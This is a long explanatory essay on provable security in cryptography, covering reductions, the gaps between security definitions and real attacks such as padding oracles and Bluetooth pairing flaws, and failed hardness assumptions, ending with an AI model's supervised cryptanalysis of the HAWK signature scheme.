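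That blocks the attack, but Goldwasser and colleagues observe that it also breaks the proof. A forger who can sign a message with a random suffix no longer gives the solver a square root of a number the solver chose, so the solver cannot use the forger to factor. The repaired scheme may well be secure, but the original theorem no longer shows it. The convention for picking out the right root when decrypting has a similar effect. If the receiver returns only roots that end in the agreed pattern, an attacker who starts from a patterned *r* normally gets *r* back and learns nothing. But an imaginary attacker who recovers only patterned messages also returns *r*, so the solver learns nothing either.

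For some years people thought this conflict was unavoidable, because any proof that turns a forger into a factoring method seemed to show an enemy how to factor with the signer's help. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided it with a scheme in which each public key includes a random string as well as two large moduli, and a signature is valid only for that string. The solver in their proof chooses the strings it gives the forger. The real signer signs under one fixed string, so an enemy who tries to use the signer as the forger gets signatures for the wrong string. Forging is as hard as factoring, even for an enemy who can ask for signatures.

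Paillier and Villar later identified conditions under which the conflict does hold for encryption schemes whose public key is a single number to be factored. If such a scheme has a proof that recovering messages is as hard as factoring, and the solver in that proof runs the attacker only on the number it is trying to factor, then anyone who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted can find the private key. Their argument generalizes the one above, using the decryption service in place of the attacker. Schemes can avoid the conflict by including a second modulus or an extra random string in the public key.

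### AES in counter mode

AES encrypts one 128-bit block at a time, and most messages are much longer. In counter mode, the sender encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES under the secret key. The outputs form a keystream, which both sides can compute and use in place of the key in a one-time pad. The sender never uses the same counter value twice under one key, since that would repeat part of the keystream.

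Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, proved this mode secure for any good block cipher. In their model, an attacker submits pairs of equal-length messages. A coin toss at the start decides whether the attacker always receives the left message encrypted or always the right one, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker's advantage is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for always being right. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

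The proof first replaces AES with a random function, an imaginary table that gives each counter value its own independent random block. The keystream is then a string of random bits that the sender never reuses, which makes it a one-time pad. The attacker's advantage is exactly zero, however much computing power the attacker has.

For the reduction, suppose an attacker does better than guessing when the sender uses AES. The solver is given a sealed box and must say whether it contains AES with a secret key or a random function. It tosses a coin to choose the attacker's left or right messages and encrypts them in counter mode, using the box to produce the keystream. It doesn't need the key, because counter mode uses only the box's outputs. If the attacker guesses the coin correctly, the solver answers "AES"; otherwise it answers "random function".

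When the box contains a random function, the attacker is right 50% of the time, so the solver answers "AES" 50% of the time. When the box contains AES, both figures rise to 60% in the example. The solver can therefore tell AES from a random function with an advantage of 10 percentage points. In general, the solver's advantage is half the attacker's. If nobody can tell AES from a random function with an advantage above some small number, then nobody can attack counter mode with an advantage above twice that number.

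There is one correction to make, because AES differs from a random function in a way that everyone knows about. Under one key it never gives the same output for two different inputs, or the receiver could not undo it, whereas a random function sometimes does. Among *q* blocks there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching, so the two differ visibly with probability at most about *q*²/2¹²⁹. The factor of two from the reduction doubles this, so that

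attacker's advantage ≤ 2δ + *q*²/2¹²⁸,

where δ is the best advantage anyone can get, with similar resources, in telling AES from a random rearrangement of all the 128-bit blocks.

The second term describes a real but tiny leak. An attacker who knows part of a message can work out the keystream for that part. Since AES does not repeat outputs, none of those keystream blocks will appear again, which rules out a few possible values for the rest of the message. For 2³² blocks, about 69 gigabytes, the term is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. At 2⁴⁸ blocks, about 4.5 petabytes, it is 1 in 4.3 billion. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, such as DES, the denominator is 2⁶⁴, so the bound reaches 1 after 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, and no longer guarantees any security.

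A sender that cannot keep track of a counter, for example because its device loses the count when the power fails, can start each message at a random counter value instead. Two messages might then use some of the same counter values and so share keystream. This adds a term to Bellare and colleagues' bound of about the number of blocks times the number of messages, divided by 2¹²⁸. With 2³² blocks spread over about a million messages, the term is about 2⁻⁷⁶. Bellare and colleagues also describe an attack that achieves nearly a third of this term, so no proof could make it much smaller.

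### Where the confidence comes from

Unlike *q*²/2¹²⁸, δ cannot be calculated. Bellare and colleagues note that its value has to come from the estimated strength of the block cipher, which is based on cryptanalysts' attempts to break it. An attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys has a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of hitting the right one. If no better method exists, δ is about 2⁻⁴⁸ and the first term is about 2⁻⁴⁷, which for 69 gigabytes of data is more than 100,000 times larger than the second term. Nearly all of the remaining risk therefore comes from the proof's assumption that AES is hard to break. The evidence for that assumption is the record of failed attacks described in the previous section, and the proof extends this heuristic confidence from AES to counter mode.

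A reduction carries confidence in a cipher over to the scheme built on it only if that confidence concerns the property the proof assumes. Damgård and Nielsen (2001), in *From Known-Plaintext Security to Chosen-Plaintext Security*, proved that counter mode can fail if the cipher is secure only against attackers who see plaintexts they did not choose. For example, a cipher could behave perfectly except on inputs beginning with 64 zeros, which it leaves unchanged. Someone who sees encryptions of random blocks will almost never come across such an input, so they will find nothing wrong. But the counter values 0, 1, 2 and so on all begin with 64 zeros, so the keystream is just the counter, and anyone can read the message. Bellare and colleagues' assumption excludes this cipher because it lets the solver choose the inputs when trying to tell the cipher from a random rearrangement. An engineer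 therefore has to check that cryptanalysts have tested the cipher in the way the proof requires. They have tested AES this way, since the differential attacks they tried all let the attacker choose the plaintexts.

### What a reduction buys

The proof for counter mode rules out many kinds of attack together, unless AES itself has a weakness. For example, the inputs in counter mode are consecutive numbers, which often differ in only one or two bits. If a differential attack could exploit those differences, it would also tell AES from a random rearrangement, which cryptanalysts have been trying to do since the AES competition. The same reasoning covers attacks that exploit patterns in the messages, or that choose each message after seeing earlier ciphertexts. Without the reduction, a careful designer would want years of study of this particular use of AES before trusting it.

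The proof guarantees only the property in the security definition, which here is secrecy. An attacker can still alter a message encrypted in counter mode as easily as one encrypted with a one-time pad.

Koblitz and Menezes criticize the field, but they accept that proofs are useful because testers can then concentrate on the assumptions and on attacks the proof doesn't rule out. They also credit proofs with making designers more precise. If a designer gets stuck while constructing a reduction, the obstacle can point to a real attack, and a change to the scheme may remove both. But they add that changes made only to make a proof work sometimes complicate a scheme and open it to attacks outside the definition. They also cite Brian Snow's observation that proofs help attackers too, who learn from them where not to waste their time.

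Cryptanalysts benefit from concentrating on one target, because attacking AES also provides evidence about counter mode and every other scheme whose proof relies on AES. But these schemes also share the risk. If someone found a fast way to tell AES from a random rearrangement, every proof that assumes AES is secure would no longer guarantee anything. The discovery would not necessarily let anyone read messages sent in counter mode, because the reduction runs in only one direction.

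## Defining the attacker, and the attacks a definition leaves out

Rabin's theorem does not protect a message that an eavesdropper can guess, such as "yes" or "no", or part of a message, such as the amount in a payment order. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set the stricter aim that someone who knows the algorithm and has the ciphertext should get no information about the message. Shannon had set the same aim for attackers with unlimited computing power, but Goldwasser and Micali limited attackers to a feasible amount, which lets the keys be short.

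### Secrecy as a guessing game

Cryptographers usually state this definition as a game like the one for counter mode, except that the attacker has the public key and is given only one ciphertext. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, a referee encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and the attacker guesses which. The score is

advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1,

the same scale as in the counter-mode proof. A scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible resources gets more than a negligible advantage.

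The game covers every kind of partial information because the attacker chooses the messages. Suppose a ciphertext revealed whether a payment was larger than $1,000. The attacker would submit orders for $500 and $5,000, and would win every time. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a more direct definition, under which the attacker can work out nothing about a message with the ciphertext that they couldn't have worked out without it. Andrew Yao proposed a third, and Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that the three are equivalent, which is some evidence that they capture the ordinary idea of secrecy. The definition does let the attacker learn a message's length, since longer messages generally have longer ciphertexts.

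An attacker can win this game against any deterministic public-key scheme, meaning one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker encrypts both messages with the public key and checks which result matches the referee's ciphertext. This gives an advantage of 1, however hard the underlying problem is. Rabin's system cannot hide a "yes" or a "no" for the same reason.

A secure scheme therefore has to use randomness. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gave one that encrypts a single bit at a time. The receiver publishes *N*, the product of two secret primes, and a second fixed number. The sender picks a random number and squares it modulo *N*. For a 0, she sends the square. For a 1, she first multiplies the square by the fixed number, again modulo *N*. Suppose *N* is 77, the fixed number is 6 and the sender picks 10. The square is 23 modulo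 77, so she sends 23 for a 0. For a 1 she sends 61, which is 6 × 23 modulo 77. The receiver divides the number he gets by his secret prime 7. If the remainder is 2, which the square of 3 also leaves, he reads a 0. If it is 5, which no square leaves, he reads a 1. The security proof assumes that nobody can tell these two kinds of number apart without the primes. The scheme is very wasteful, because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as *N*. With a 2,048-bit *N*, a one-kilobyte email grows to two megabytes.

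### Attackers who can get messages decrypted

In this game the attacker has only the public key. Rabin's system had already shown what can happen when an attacker can also have chosen ciphertexts decrypted, and around 1990 theorists wrote a stronger game in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one the referee sent. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails this test. Suppose the attacker receives 61. Multiplying it by 4, a square, gives 244, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 77. Since 13 is a different ciphertext of the same bit, the attacker may have it decrypted and so learn the bit.

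The rule that lets an attacker request decryptions looks artificial, since few people would do this for an adversary, but an attack can succeed with much less. The one Bleichenbacher published in 1998, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, needs just one bit of information about each decrypted message. He wrote that vulnerability to chosen-ciphertext attacks was often considered "only a theoretical weakness".

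The attack concerns RSA messages formatted under a standard called PKCS #1. A valid message starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 0 and the data. Many servers returned an error if a decrypted message did not have this form. RSA encrypts a number *m* by raising it to a published power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. If the attacker multiplies the ciphertext by *s*ᵉ, the server decrypts the result to the remainder of *m* × *s* after division by *N*. By checking whether the server returns an error, the attacker can find out whether this remainder has the right format for any chosen *s*.

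A small example shows how much each answer reveals. Let *N* be 1,003, and let a message be valid if it is a three-digit number beginning with 2. The attacker has recorded an encryption of 234 and knows only that the message *m* is between 200 and 299. He sends the server ciphertexts for 2*m*, 3*m* and so on, and the server rejects them all until 14*m*. Since 14 × 234 is 3,276, which leaves a remainder of 267 when divided by 1,003, the server accepts it. The attacker then finds every *m* in his range for which 14*m* leaves a remainder between 200 and 299. Only the numbers from 230 to 236 qualify, so one acceptance has cut the candidates from 100 to seven.

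Bleichenbacher cautiously estimated that, with a 1,024-bit key, a random multiple has the right format about once in 364,000 tries. After about three successes, the attacker knows enough to choose multipliers that succeed about once in 11 tries, and each success then halves the remaining range. The whole attack takes about a million (2²⁰) ciphertexts.

SSL 3.0, the protocol that web browsers then used to set up encrypted connections, was open to this attack. A browser sent the server a secret value encrypted with RSA, and the server sent back an alert if the format was wrong. SSL later checked that the browser knew the secret, but by then the attacker had learned whether the format was right. He could record someone else's connection, open a million of his own and recover the secret that protected the recorded one. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* mentions that a new version of the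 standard followed, along with patches for people who kept the old one.

The new version included a format called OAEP, which came with a proof of chosen-ciphertext security. In 2001 James Manger showed how to attack it. Ciphertexts could fail at different stages of decryption, and an attacker who could tell the stages apart by the wording or timing of an error could recover the message with far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher had needed. The proof did not rule this out because the game it relied on tells the attacker that a ciphertext was rejected but gives no information about the reason or the timing.

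### Padding in SSL and TLS

Something similar happened several times in the part of SSL that protects the data itself. Once the two sides share secret keys, the sender attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. The tag is a short string computed from the message and a key. SSL and its successor TLS compute the tag, then encrypt the message and the tag together.

Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, found that adding an authentication tag to a message and then encrypting both is not safe in general. In his counterexample, the sender writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then applies a one-time pad. This cipher has perfect secrecy, but an attacker can flip both bits of a pair in transit and watch whether the receiver accepts the message. If the pair stood for a 1, it still does, and the receiver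 accepts. If it stood for a 0, it becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects. The attacker therefore learns the bit, however good the tag is.

Krawczyk also proved that the order is secure with the kinds of encryption that SSL used in practice, including cipher block chaining (CBC). In CBC the sender combines each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block, or with a starting block if it is the first, flipping bits as in the one-time pad. The sender then encrypts the result with a block cipher. Krawczyk concluded in his abstract that current implementations using these kinds of encryption "are safe", but he warned in the paper that seemingly harmless changes to the encryption could be fatal.

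His simplified model left out padding, the extra bytes that fill up the last block, and gave every message a fresh random starting block. TLS 1.0 added padding after computing the tag, so the tag did not protect it. The padding had to be one byte of value 0, two bytes of value 1, three bytes of value 2, and so on.

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how to decrypt messages by learning whether their padding is valid, and in 2003 he and three colleagues carried out the attack on TLS. The attacker puts a block of his own in front of the ciphertext block he wants to read. The receiver decrypts the target block and XORs the result with the attacker's block, so each byte he changes alters the corresponding byte of the supposed message. He tries up to 256 values for the last byte until the padding is valid, which nearly always means that the last byte of the message has come out as 0. If this happens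 when his byte is 90, the block cipher's output for that position is also 90. If the byte in the genuine preceding block was 17, the original message byte is 90 XOR 17, which is 75, the code for the letter K. To find the byte before it, he then aims for padding of two bytes that are both 1. A 16-byte block takes about 2,000 attempts on average.

The receiver rejects all these forgeries because the tag is wrong. But OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, checked the tag only if the padding was valid, so it returned an error sooner when the padding was bad. Each error ended the connection, so the attack needed a secret that the victim sent repeatedly in the same position, such as a password that a program resubmits automatically. In a mailing-list exchange, Stiglic (2003), *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, quotes Bodo Moeller of OpenSSL, who noted that padding the message before computing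 the tag would have avoided the problem.

TLS 1.1, published in 2006, kept the old order. It told implementers to return the same error for bad padding as for a bad tag, and to check the tag even when the padding was bad, as though there were no padding. The specification acknowledged that this left "a small timing channel" but said it was not believed to be large enough to exploit.

In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton published a proof, this time including the padding, that the scheme protects messages and to some extent hides their length, provided that decryption does not reveal why it failed. They warned that the proof might not apply if different failures produced different errors. In the same year Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo exploited Krawczyk's other simplification. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of one message as the starting block of the next,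 so an attacker who could insert text into the victim's connection knew the starting block in advance. To test a guess about an earlier block, the attacker could insert a block based on that guess and chosen to cancel out the starting block. If the guess was correct, the earlier block's ciphertext appeared again.

Paterson then helped to break the version he had proved secure. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson measured the timing difference that the TLS 1.1 specification had dismissed. Suppose a forged record decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the tag takes 20. If the padding is invalid, the receiver assumes there is none and computes a tag over the other 44 bytes plus 13 bytes of header, 57 in all. The hash function works on chunks of 64 bytes and adds at least 9 bytes, so it needs two chunks. If there are at least two bytes of valid padding, at most 55 bytes remain to be hashed.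 These fit into one chunk with the 9 extra bytes, so the receiver answers slightly sooner.

The basic attack took about eight million connections to read a block, and the attacker had to be on the same local network. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that if malicious code in the victim's browser opened the connections, the attack would take about 8,000 for each byte of a login cookie. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to this attack or a variant. They pointed out that the attack does not contradict the 2011 theorem, since real implementations failed to meet one of its conditions. Koblitz and Menezes conclude more bluntly that the theorem did not apply to practice. Both are right, but a user of TLS in 2012 could not tell from the theorem whether her server met the condition. In 2018, TLS 1.3 replaced CBC with modes that combine encryption and authentication, such as one built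 on counter mode.

### Bluetooth pairing

Bluetooth's designers considered a different attacker, an intruder who sits between two devices while they agree on a key. The devices use an elliptic curve, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* modulo a large prime, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Both devices know a public point *P*. One picks a secret number *s* and sends *sP*, which is *P* added to itself *s* times. The other picks *t* and sends *tP*. Both can then compute *stP*, whose *x*-coordinate becomes their shared key. To catch an intruder who substitutes other points, each device computes a six-digit number from the points and some random values, and the owner confirms that the two displays match. The designers aimed to limit an intruder's chance of success to one in a million.

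Lindell (2009), in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, gave what he called a "rigorous proof" that this mode is secure under stated assumptions about its cryptographic functions. His analysis treated the curve as an abstract set of elements with an addition rule and no coordinates. The six digits in his version therefore depended on the whole of each point, whereas in the actual standard they depended only on the *x*-coordinates.

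About nine years later, Biham and Neumann exploited the difference in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*. The intruder forwards both points but changes each *y*-coordinate to 0. The displays still match because the *x*-coordinates are unchanged. The altered point (*x*, 0) normally lies on a curve with a different *b*. The formulas for adding points do not use *b*, so a device that doesn't check whether the point is on the right curve computes a result as usual.

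Under the curve's addition rule, the negative of (*x*, *y*) is (*x*, −*y*). A point with *y* = 0 is therefore its own negative, so adding it to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero, and adding it once more gives the point back. A device's secret number sets how many copies of the point are added together. An even number produces zero, which popular implementations write as (0, 0), and an odd one produces the altered point. If the devices originally sent points with *x*-coordinates *x*₁ and *x*₂, there are four equally likely cases, depending on whether each secret number is even or odd.

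| First device's secret | Second device's secret | First device's key | Second device's key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | Pairing succeeds and the intruder knows the key |
| even | odd | 0 | *x*₁ | Keys differ, pairing fails |
| odd | even | *x*₂ | 0 | Keys differ, pairing fails |
| odd | odd | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | Keys differ, pairing fails |

The intruder succeeds only if both secrets are even, which has probability ½ × ½ = 25%. An intruder who stays in the middle can raise this to 50%. Each device has only two possible keys, and a check message from the first device reveals which one it holds. The intruder then has to guess only the other device's key, which he does correctly half the time, and he can then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between the devices.

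In Lindell's version the two devices would have computed their digits from different points, and the displays would almost certainly have disagreed. His definition of the attacker already included people who alter messages, so a stronger definition would not have helped. He missed the attack because he had described a slightly different protocol. Devices could also have stopped the attack by checking that each point they received lay on the right curve, but the Bluetooth specification only recommended this check, as one of three options. Most manufacturers chose instead to change their keys often, which does nothing to stop this attack. Biham and Neumann found vulnerable products from most of the major chip makers, which then began work on patches.

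*Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* (Fischlin and Sanina, 2021) lists more differences between the proof and the standard. For example, Lindell assumed that devices use fresh secrets each time, while the standard lets them reuse secrets. A larger problem is that most analyses cover one way of pairing at a time. In one attack, the intruder pairs with one device in the mode where the user types in a number, and with the other in the mode where the user compares numbers. The user then types the number from one connection into the other and approves both. In a test, none of 40 users noticed. Fischlin and Sanina conclude that nobody can prove the full set of Bluetooth modes secure in the usual sense. They prove a weaker guarantee, that later connections are safe if no intruder interfered when the two devices first paired.

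### Side channels

The definitions in this section treat encryption as a calculation with inputs and outputs. A real device also takes time, draws power and gives off radiation, and all of these can depend on the key. For example, a simple check compares a 16-byte tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can time this precisely tries values for the first byte until the rejection comes slightly later, then moves on to the second. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas a blind search would take about 2¹²⁸.

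A defense against one side channel can make another attack possible. Engineers often add dummy steps so that a device takes the same time whether a bit of the key is 0 or 1. But an attacker who can disturb the chip, for instance by briefly changing its power supply, can find the dummy steps, because an error in one does not change the final result.

Since the 2000s, theorists have tried to cover all side channels in one definition, called leakage resilience. Theorems about it typically assume that the attacker learns no more than some fraction of the key, such as half its bits. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit, since what leaks depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker can get. They also argue that schemes designed to meet the definition tend to be slower and more complicated, which makes practical countermeasures harder to add. They think engineers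 must deal with each channel as it turns up. That seems right for a chip in an attacker's hands, but timing over a network is easier to handle, because a programmer can often write code whose running time does not depend on secret data.

A definition can also leave out how messages arrive. In the usual game, the attacker submits a complete message and then gets its encryption. But a smart card may encrypt each block on arrival, so the attacker sees one ciphertext block before choosing the next message block. Antoine Joux, Gwenaëlle Martinet and Frédéric Valette showed that CBC is not secure against such an attacker, for much the same reason that predictable starting blocks were a problem in TLS.

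### Signatures in an online lottery

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proposed the standard definition of a secure signature in 1984. The attacker may obtain signatures on any messages they choose, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. The definition does not forbid claiming someone else's signature as one's own. Signatures on paper were the obvious model, and nobody had a reason to do this with them.

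Koblitz and Menezes give the example of an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Alice's number wins. Before she claims the prize, Bob constructs a new key pair under which her signature on that number is also valid, registers the public key in his own name and collects the money. This is not a forgery under the definition, because Bob has not produced a signature under Alice's key. RSA permits the attack if users may choose their own exponent *e*, because Bob can pick primes that make a suitable *e* easy to compute. The attack fails if everybody must use the same *e*, although engineers would normally expect more variety in the keys to make a system safer.

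In 2015 a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, was found to be vulnerable to this attack. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any site and then intercepted its traffic. The developers fixed the protocol before deploying it.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of provable security can reply that a precise definition lets people say exactly what it leaves out. The 2013 attack on TLS violated a condition stated in the 2011 proof. An engineer relying only on a record of failed attacks would have had no such list of conditions to check. Definitions have also improved in response to attacks, and sometimes ahead of them. The chosen-ciphertext game, designed to exclude schemes of the kind Bleichenbacher broke, was published several years before his attack. Later definitions for encryption require both secrecy and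 protection against tampering. Later analyses of Bluetooth use the *x*-coordinate where the standard does.

This is a good defence of definitions as a way of learning, but it is less reassuring for people who rely on a proof when it is published. In the padding and Bluetooth cases, the omission became obvious only after someone found an attack or compared the model with the real protocol line by line. Users also had to notice the conditions, which is hard when they read in an abstract that current implementations are safe. Old definitions can also have problems that go unnoticed for years, such as the discrepancies that Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found in the chosen-ciphertext game in 2009.

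Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping safeguards that a proof does not require, much as designers of block ciphers use more rounds than known attacks can break. Their example is a rule that signers include their public key in every message they sign. Security under the 1984 definition does not require this rule, but the rule would have stopped Bob from claiming Alice's prize.

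## The assumptions behind a proof

A protocol can be insecure even if its proof describes it correctly and defines the attacker well, because the problem the proof assumes to be hard may turn out to be easy. Nobody can prove such an assumption, so cryptographers have to judge it. They trust it more if the problem is simple to state, many people have studied it for a long time, and those people had something to gain by solving it.

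### Factoring and made-to-order problems

Factoring does well by these standards. Anyone can understand the task of splitting 8,051 into 83 × 97, mathematicians worked on it for centuries before it had any use in cryptography, and a fast method would make its finder famous. But predictions about it have been badly wrong. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 through *Scientific American* to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number, and Ron Rivest estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers did it in 1994, in roughly eight months, mainly because better methods had appeared. Progress was still gradual and public, so users had time to choose longer keys. The largest such number factored by 2020 had 250 digits (829 bits) and took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. Current keys have at least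 2,048 bits.

Also in 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Nobody has built one, but NIST has been choosing replacements for factoring-based cryptography since 2016. Their security depends on the difficulty of other problems, some of them much newer than factoring.

Moni Naor proposed in 2003 that a good assumption should be falsifiable. Someone should be able to publish a challenge, such as a large number to factor, that an attacker could solve if the assumption were false, and anyone should be able to check the solution. In a 2015 position paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai worried that many new assumptions were complicated and hard to separate from the schemes that relied on them. In the extreme case, the assumption is simply that the scheme is secure, which makes the theorem true but worthless. Milder cases are harder to spot, because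 the assumption may look like a problem in number theory while containing the scheme's own public key and everything the attacker would see. Only someone attacking that scheme would study such an assumption. Goldwasser and Kalai wanted assumptions that people can state without mentioning any scheme.

### Multilinear maps

Multilinear maps show how quickly a made-to-order assumption can fail. With Diffie-Hellman, two people can agree on a key by each publishing one value. A function called a pairing extends this to three people, because it lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers once without learning either. A multilinear map would allow more multiplications, so larger groups could agree on a key in the same way.

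Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi published the first candidate multilinear map in 2013. Later that year, Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi published a version that used ordinary whole numbers, and ran a key exchange among seven parties with it. Both constructions hide a number by adding random noise to an encoded form of it, and both include a public value that lets anyone test whether an encoding hides zero. Their security depended on new assumptions about these particular encodings, with no reduction from any older problem.

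In late 2014 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the zero test to break the whole-number version. Each successful test produced an exact equation in the secret values, and with enough equations the attacker could recover all of those values in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the key. By the end of 2015 other attacks had broken key agreement based on the first candidate, on a third candidate and on a repaired version of the whole-number one.

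Other researchers had used these maps to build program obfuscation, which makes a program's code unreadable without changing what the program does. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a new construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

### SIKE

SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had a much longer record. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying key exchange in 2011, and a team submitted SIKE to NIST in 2017. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the private key. On a single-core PC, the attack took about an hour for the smallest parameters NIST was considering and about 21 hours for the largest.

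The private key in SIKE is a path through a large network of elliptic curves, and the public key gives the curve at the end of it. The general problem of finding a path between two given curves still looks hard. But to let the two sides combine their paths, each side also publishes where its path sends two fixed points. Castryck and Decru's attack used these points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Christophe Petit had warned in 2017 that such points helped an attacker against unbalanced versions of the scheme, which nobody proposed to use.

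SIKE's security proof was valid, but it relied on the false assumption that the path is hard to find even with the extra points. People who cited years of research on isogenies, the maps that make up these paths, were partly citing work on a different problem. SQIsign, a signature scheme that publishes no such points about its secret path, is still in NIST's competition. The eleven years of study had also come mostly from a small group of specialists, few of whom knew the area of geometry that Kani's theorem belongs to.

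### What HAWK's proof assumed

HAWK is a signature scheme from 2022, also designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points. A basis is a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations give every point of the grid. HAWK uses the simplest grid, which contains all points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is a basis for this grid, and the public key contains only the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them.

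For a two-dimensional example, take the basis (2, 1) and (1, 1). The squared lengths are 5 and 2, and the inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. An attacker who knows only these three numbers looks for whole numbers *x* and *y* with

5*x*² + 6*xy* + 2*y*² = 1,

because they describe a step of length 1. The pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 2) both work, and the two steps are at right angles, so together they reveal the grid. From them the attacker can compute a key that signs as well as the original. A few guesses are enough here, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

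Recovering the key this way is a form of the lattice isomorphism problem. HAWK's proof needed a second assumption, because every signature also gives the attacker a short vector. In slides from 2025, Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, describes the proof as showing that anyone who can forge a signature can solve the "one more shortest vector problem", which is to find a new short vector after receiving many. A vector that follows trivially from the ones supplied, such as one of them with its signs reversed, does not count as new.

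The first definition of the game excluded too few symmetries. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that turned any supplied vector into another of the same length, so anyone could win the game immediately. The designers added that symmetry to the list of trivial ones and kept the proof. The flaw did not let anyone forge signatures, because the proof shows only that a forger could win the game. But the change was close to what Goldwasser and Kalai had warned about, an assumption that designers could adjust until the theorem applied to their scheme again.

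Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then showed that knowing another nontrivial symmetry would let an attacker at least halve the number of dimensions in the key-recovery problem, and with it the bits of security. They thought it plausible that no others were easy to find. When NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026, its report listed better understanding of HAWK's and SQIsign's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge, according to a reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

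### The symmetry that Claude found

The challenge lasted about ten weeks. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave project-management advice.

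Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe the attack in full in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK builds its numbers from powers of a symbol ζ, much as polynomials are built from powers of *x*. Replacing ζ by −ζ reverses the sign of every odd power and keeps all sums and products consistent. Earlier attacks on related schemes relied instead on complex conjugation, which did not help against HAWK.

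Applying the sign change to the secret basis *B* gives a second basis, τ(*B*), and the matrix *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*) converts *B* into τ(*B*). The attacker knows neither basis, but *V* satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with *n* dimensions, where *n* is the number in the scheme's name. The original lattice has 2*n*. *V* is one of the shortest vectors in the new lattice, and the attacker can find it by solving shortest-vector problems in only *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns *V* into a working key.

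The table compares the attack with the best earlier one. The third column uses a common convention that counts one call to a shortest-vector solver. The last column gives the estimated number of logic gates for the whole attack.

| Version | Dimension to solve | One call | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, now 129 | 2⁶², now 2³⁸ | no total given |
| HAWK-512 | 452, now 257 | 2¹³², now 2⁷⁵ | 2¹⁵⁰, now 2¹⁰⁸ |
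| HAWK-1024 | 940, now 513 | 2²⁷⁴, now 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸, now 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's announcement put the work previously needed to break HAWK-256 at 2⁶⁴, four times the figure in its paper, though the difference hardly matters. The new figure, 2³⁸, is a conventional measure and not a count of machine steps. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores, which is about 2⁵² clock cycles at three billion cycles a second. HAWK-256 was a practice target that its designers published for cryptanalysts, and nobody proposed to deploy it.

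Anthropic's claim that the attack halves HAWK's key strength is roughly right for the dimensions, but the proven totals fall by less, from 150 bits to 108 for HAWK-512. Straznickas and Weis also give estimates based on how lattice algorithms usually behave, and these are near half, at about 81 bits for HAWK-512 and 147 for HAWK-1024. Both versions remain impractical to attack.

### Confirmation and withdrawal

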